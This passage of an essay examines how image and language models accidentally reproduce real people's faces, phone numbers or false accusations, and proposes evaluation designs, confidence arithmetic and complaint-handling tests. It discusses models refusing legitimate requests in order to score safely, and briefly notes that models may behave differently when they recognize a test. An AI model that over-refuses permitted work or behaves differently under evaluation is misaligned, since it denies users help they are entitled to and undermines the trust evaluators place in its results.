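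The model has nothing to unlearn about the nurse, but an output filter would help her. It would check generated faces against those of people who have complained and agreed to be listed. Because it needs only those people's faces, it avoids the database dilemma. By the estimate used for the table, adding one person would reject only about one invented face in 22 million. The filter would keep the generator from producing the nurse's likeness for the next customer, though it wouldn't change the posters already on the wall.

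Such a list could repeat the David Mayer mistake with faces. Other living people look like the nurse too, and if the filter covered uploaded photographs, one of them might try to brighten the colours in a holiday snapshot and get a refusal with no explanation. The developer should therefore apply the filter only to faces the model invents, and leave edits of uploaded photographs to the rules against impersonation. The filter also works only while the developer runs the model. Once a company has published the weights, anyone can generate faces without the filter on their own computer, and complaining to the company won't stop them.

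## How could an evaluation test whether a model protects them?

AI companies run many safety tests before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards or model cards. Most of the published tests that involve real people measure how the model responds when someone asks for an improper picture or an imitation. A model could pass them all and still put the nurse's face on the dental poster, because nobody asked for her likeness.

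### What developers test now

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which the company wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and counted how many such images got past its filters. Fabricated or compromising pictures of real people fall into a category called "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. In that category, the two new models showed an unsafe image for 1.64% and 1.53% of the prompts, compared with 2.08% for the previous model, but the difference could be chance. OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people. If an innocent prompt returned a stranger's face, the image would count as safe, because a picture of a smiling woman in a dentist's chair breaks no policy.

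OpenAI did test these image models for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, by having them write their reasoning and answers inside pictures. Other companies also consider such dangers when they release models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the version for general use has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

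OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how testers tried to make new voice models impersonate people and identify speakers. It reports that the models followed OpenAI's impersonation policy by default, but gives no rates. OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o came closer to measuring accidental resemblance, because they checked whether the voice drifted from the approved one. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* quotes OpenAI's admission that "unintentional voice generation still exists as a weakness of the model."

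Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video model, names deliberate misuse and "unintentional model failure modes through benign use" as its two main safety concerns. The second describes the nurse's problem well, but the card has no score for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) compares image models on visual quality, infographics and editing, but it also has no score for likeness or memorization.

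Google's tests of language models are more relevant. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company took over 700,000 documents from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. An automatic detector then searched the memorized passages for personal information and found none. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports the same result for a family of smaller models. The detector uses broad rules and tends to overcount, which makes a result of zero more convincing.

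However, this test measures only the copying of long passages. The version used for *VaultGemma* (2025) ran on about a million samples and counted a passage as exactly memorized only if all 50 tokens matched. A model that put the nurse's real number into a newly worded sentence would pass, even though a chatbot user would normally receive the number that way. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that a failed extraction attempt doesn't show that a model has memorized nothing.

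### Secrets the model was given

Several recent academic benchmarks test whether an AI assistant protects private information it was given for a task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses one of them, PrivacyLens, which has 493 scenarios. In a typical scenario, the assistant has read somebody's email or calendar and has to write a message. It fails if the message contains something inappropriate for the recipient to know.

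*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the recipient of a message could work out a sensitive fact that the message never mentions. In this test, three current models that were told to protect privacy almost never stated sensitive facts outright, but they still gave them away indirectly in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases.

*MedPriv-Bench* (2026) scores nine models on leakage and usefulness when they answer medical questions. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced one kind of leakage from 36.1% to 6.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but hardly changed Qwen 3.6's behaviour.

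None of these benchmarks would catch the error that sent a pharmacy's customers to Fernando. The chatbot had no file about him to keep secret, so it could have scored perfectly and still given out his number. *InferPriv* is still relevant to testing for accidental resemblance, because a story can identify a real dentist by town, age and speciality without naming the dentist.

### Ordinary prompts and a comparison group

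A test for accidental resemblance should use prompts that don't ask for a particular person. Ideally, the developer would draw them at random from the real requests of users who have consented. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-Live, using recordings that people had chosen to share, after removing personal details. But it built the test around cases that its older models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often failures occur in normal use.

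Outside researchers can't sample a company's traffic, but they can write ordinary prompts. The T-shirt experiments in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* used at most about 32,000 images and one graphics card, so a university could easily repeat them for each new open model. But the product phrases in those prompts target a known weakness, so the results would identify failures without showing how often they occur in ordinary use.

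The test also needs a comparison group, because a model can correctly complete some text it hasn't memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, to complete passages from Wikipedia. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages it had been trained on. It also did so for about 1.8% of similar passages written after its training ended, which it can't have memorized, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable text.

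The same comparison would work for people. Suppose a developer recruits 2,000 volunteers who have few pictures online and adds the photographs of a randomly chosen half to the training data. Testers then look for all the volunteers in the model's output. If they find 40 of the 1,000 whose photographs were used and 10 of the 1,000 whose photographs were not, chance explains about 10 of the 40. The other 30 are probably leaks, although testers can't tell which matches those are.

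For a model that already exists, the developer would have to search the training data for the volunteers and use those it doesn't find as the comparison group. The two groups should be similar in age, sex, skin tone, and the number and quality of their photographs. This method is less reliable than assigning volunteers to the groups by coin toss, because the search could miss someone in the background of a stranger's holiday picture.

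To judge a single training member, testers can use Cooper and colleagues' formula. They give everyone a score, such as the highest similarity between that person and any output, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of outsiders who score at least as high) / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the number of outsiders. With 999 outsiders, a member who scores higher than all of them gets *p* = 0.001. This would be strong evidence if the testers had chosen that member in advance. If they check 1,000 members, about one will reach that level by luck.

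### Recognizers, judges and four scores

No single face recognizer is reliable enough for this test. For the same synthetic faces, two recognizers gave leakage rates of 0.3% and 97.4%, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues got 8.8% when they averaged five. They also found that recognizers make more mistakes when a face is distorted, partly hidden or turned sharply away. Testers should therefore publish each recognizer's result and have people make the final decision about the closest pairs.

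Some judges should be strangers to the volunteers and others their friends or relatives, because these groups notice different things. The judges shouldn't know which volunteers were in the training data. Testers should include pairs of photographs of two real lookalikes, and pairs that show the same person twice. If the judges accept the real lookalikes as often as the generated matches, the generated faces are no more confusing than ordinary doubles.

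The results should include four separate scores, since each problem has a different remedy.

| Score | What testers count | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Outputs that repeat all or part of a training example | The training data |
| Identity leakage | Matches with members beyond the rate for outsiders | Volunteers in both groups |
| Chance matches | Outputs that judges mistake for an outsider | Outsiders and judges |
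| Invented details | Wrong phone numbers, false accusations, risky names | Public records and volunteers |

A test for copying should compare parts of pictures, so that it catches a real face on a new T-shirt. It also shouldn't rely on the model producing the same picture twice. The T-shirt researchers traced some copies only by searching the shops' own pictures, because no other output resembled them.

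Studies of leakage, such as the one by Makhlouf and colleagues, usually exclude invented details, but for Fernando these may be the whole problem. Testers could ask a model for the phone numbers of several thousand small businesses, with web search on and then off, and compare the answers with the businesses' own pages. By the estimate given earlier, about half of all random Spanish mobile numbers reach somebody, so testers could count every wrong number outside the ranges reserved for fiction without ringing any of them.

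To test for false accusations, testers could ask the model "Who is…?" about volunteers and check the answers. The test should also include people with well-documented convictions, because otherwise a model that declared everyone innocent would get a perfect score.

### How many outputs are enough?

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its models. At a failure rate of one in a million, about 3,000 images a week would reproduce somebody's photograph.

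A test can't prove that a rate is zero, but it can set an upper limit. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 10,000 clean images show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At OpenAI's volume, that would still allow 900,000 failures a week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million clean images, and more if they find any failures.

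| Failures found | Outputs needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

The developer has to choose a row in advance. If it keeps adding outputs until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The first row needs the fewest images but is the easiest to fail. A model with a true rate of one in 2 million, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 3 million clean images, so a careful developer would plan for a larger test.

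People generate 3 million images with OpenAI's models in about ten minutes, so producing that many is easier than making them independent. If the images came from 6,000 prompts with 500 images each, finding no copies would show only that fewer than one prompt in 2,000 reliably produces a copy. Copying tends to depend on the prompt, as the T-shirts showed, so 3 million different prompts would be better. If the software misses half of the copies, the test needs 6 million images instead.

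The same arithmetic applies to Google's result for Gemini 2.5. If the 700,000 documents were a random sample, finding no personal information means that fewer than about one document in 230,000 would leak any in this test. That rate still allows up to about 4,300 leaks in a billion such documents.

Chance matches need a different calculation, because nearly every realistic face has a double somewhere, and no developer could reduce the share that do to one in a million. Testers can instead measure how often generated faces match a fixed group of people. At the earlier estimate of 370 doubles per face among 8 billion people, 3 million generated faces should produce about 1,400 software matches with a group of 10,000 volunteers. That is enough to compare two models, and people could still check every pair.

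### Counting harm as well as matches

Suppose one model produces ten matches, all bystanders in crowd scenes, and another produces two, both shown as criminals in realistic news reports. The second model has the lower count but is probably more dangerous. Testers could weight each match, such as 1 for a bystander and 100 for an alleged criminal, which makes the totals 10 and 200. The weights are a matter of judgement, so testers should also publish the count for each type of scene so that readers can apply their own weights.

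A random sample of requests may contain very few of the dangerous scenes, so testers should add a second set of prompts for villains, crime reconstructions and medical advertisements. They should report its results separately so that they don't distort the rate for ordinary use.

The count also doesn't show how matches are distributed. If a chatbot gives out 1,000 wrong numbers belonging to 1,000 people, each may get one puzzling call, but if it gives out the same number 1,000 times, one person may have to change phones. An evaluation should therefore report the total alongside the number of different people affected and the most matches for any one of them. A test for numbers repeated across unrelated businesses might have flagged Fernando's before the calls began.

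### Scoring needless refusals

A model that refuses every request will never harm a lookalike or give out a wrong number, so an evaluation should pair each risky request with a legitimate one to avoid counting blanket refusal as success. For example, it could pair a request for a private mobile number with one for a mayor's office number, or a request about a landlord with no fraud conviction with one about a landlord who has one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for the company's general safety rules, plotting how safely the model handled harmful requests against how helpful it was with legitimate ones.

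Here are invented results for three chatbots, each asked for the numbers of 1,000 real pharmacies.

| Chatbot | Right number | Wrong number | No number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 920 | 5 | 75 |

C is better than A in both respects. Choosing between B and C is a judgement, because C gives 420 more right numbers than B but also five more wrong ones. C is preferable if one wrong number does less harm than 84 failures to help. Reporting only the count of wrong numbers would make B look like the best chatbot, even though it fails to help half its users.

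Image models can avoid risk in less obvious ways, such as turning every villain into a cartoon or showing people only from behind. The test should record how many requests for a realistic face the model fulfils, and how varied the faces are.

### Should this be a standard evaluation?

The people affected can't do this testing themselves, because they don't have the developer's training data, request records or computers. The nurse, for example, sees only one poster. Testing once before the first release isn't enough, because even harmless further training can make a model reveal more personal information, as the trivia experiment with Enron addresses showed. A standard test would let a hospital or a film studio compare models before choosing one and show whether a new safeguard has any effect.

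Publishing a failure rate would help claimants argue that the harm was foreseeable, which gives companies a reason not to do it voluntarily. A rule requiring every large developer to publish would at least remove the disadvantage of being the only one to do so.

There is no agreement on how alike two faces must be to count as a match, or how many matches are too many. Models can still be compared without an agreed threshold for likeness. If a new model produces fewer matches than the old one with every recognizer, at every threshold and according to the judges, it has improved whichever threshold is right. The question of how many matches are too many has no technical answer, and it would be premature to set a pass mark for chance resemblance. Phone numbers are easier to evaluate, because a pharmacy's number is either right or wrong.

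The test could itself intrude on people's privacy, since it needs a collection of identifiable faces. Consent answers much of this objection, especially if an independent tester holds the photographs and deletes them afterwards. But relying on consent also limits what the test can show. Cooper and colleagues' formula requires 999,999 outsiders to support a claim about one person at a false-positive rate of one in a million. A collection that size would be close to a universal face register, which hardly anyone wants. With 10,000 volunteers, testers can estimate rates for groups well but can seldom settle an individual complaint. Volunteers may also look different from the general public, so testers would have to recruit widely.

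Scoring refusals deals with the crudest kind of gaming. A developer could still train its filter on the volunteers' faces and protect nobody else, so the tester should keep the faces secret and replace some of them each year. Language models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Models are less likely to recognize a test made up of ordinary requests, because it looks just like normal use.

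The most serious objection to testing is that the money would do more good if it were spent on helping people after they are harmed. Whether a chance resemblance hurts the nurse depends on where somebody publishes the picture, how many of her patients see it and how quickly it comes down. A test of the model can't measure any of that, and even an excellent score wouldn't help her get the poster removed. The objection seems largely right for chance matches between faces. An occasional study would probably be enough for those, and developers should spend more on handling complaints.

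The objection is much weaker for copied photographs, invented numbers and false accusations. Developers can prevent many of these, and the victims often can't seek redress because they never learn what the model produced. Fernando found out only because one caller sent him a screenshot. Tests for these three could become standard now.

Testers can also measure how well a company fixes the problem when someone complains. A volunteer whose number or face appears in the output could file an ordinary complaint without revealing that it is part of a test. The testers would record how long the company takes to reply, whether the output stops, and whether it returns when someone rephrases the request or the company updates the model. They would also check that the fix hasn't blocked the volunteer's namesakes or lookalikes.
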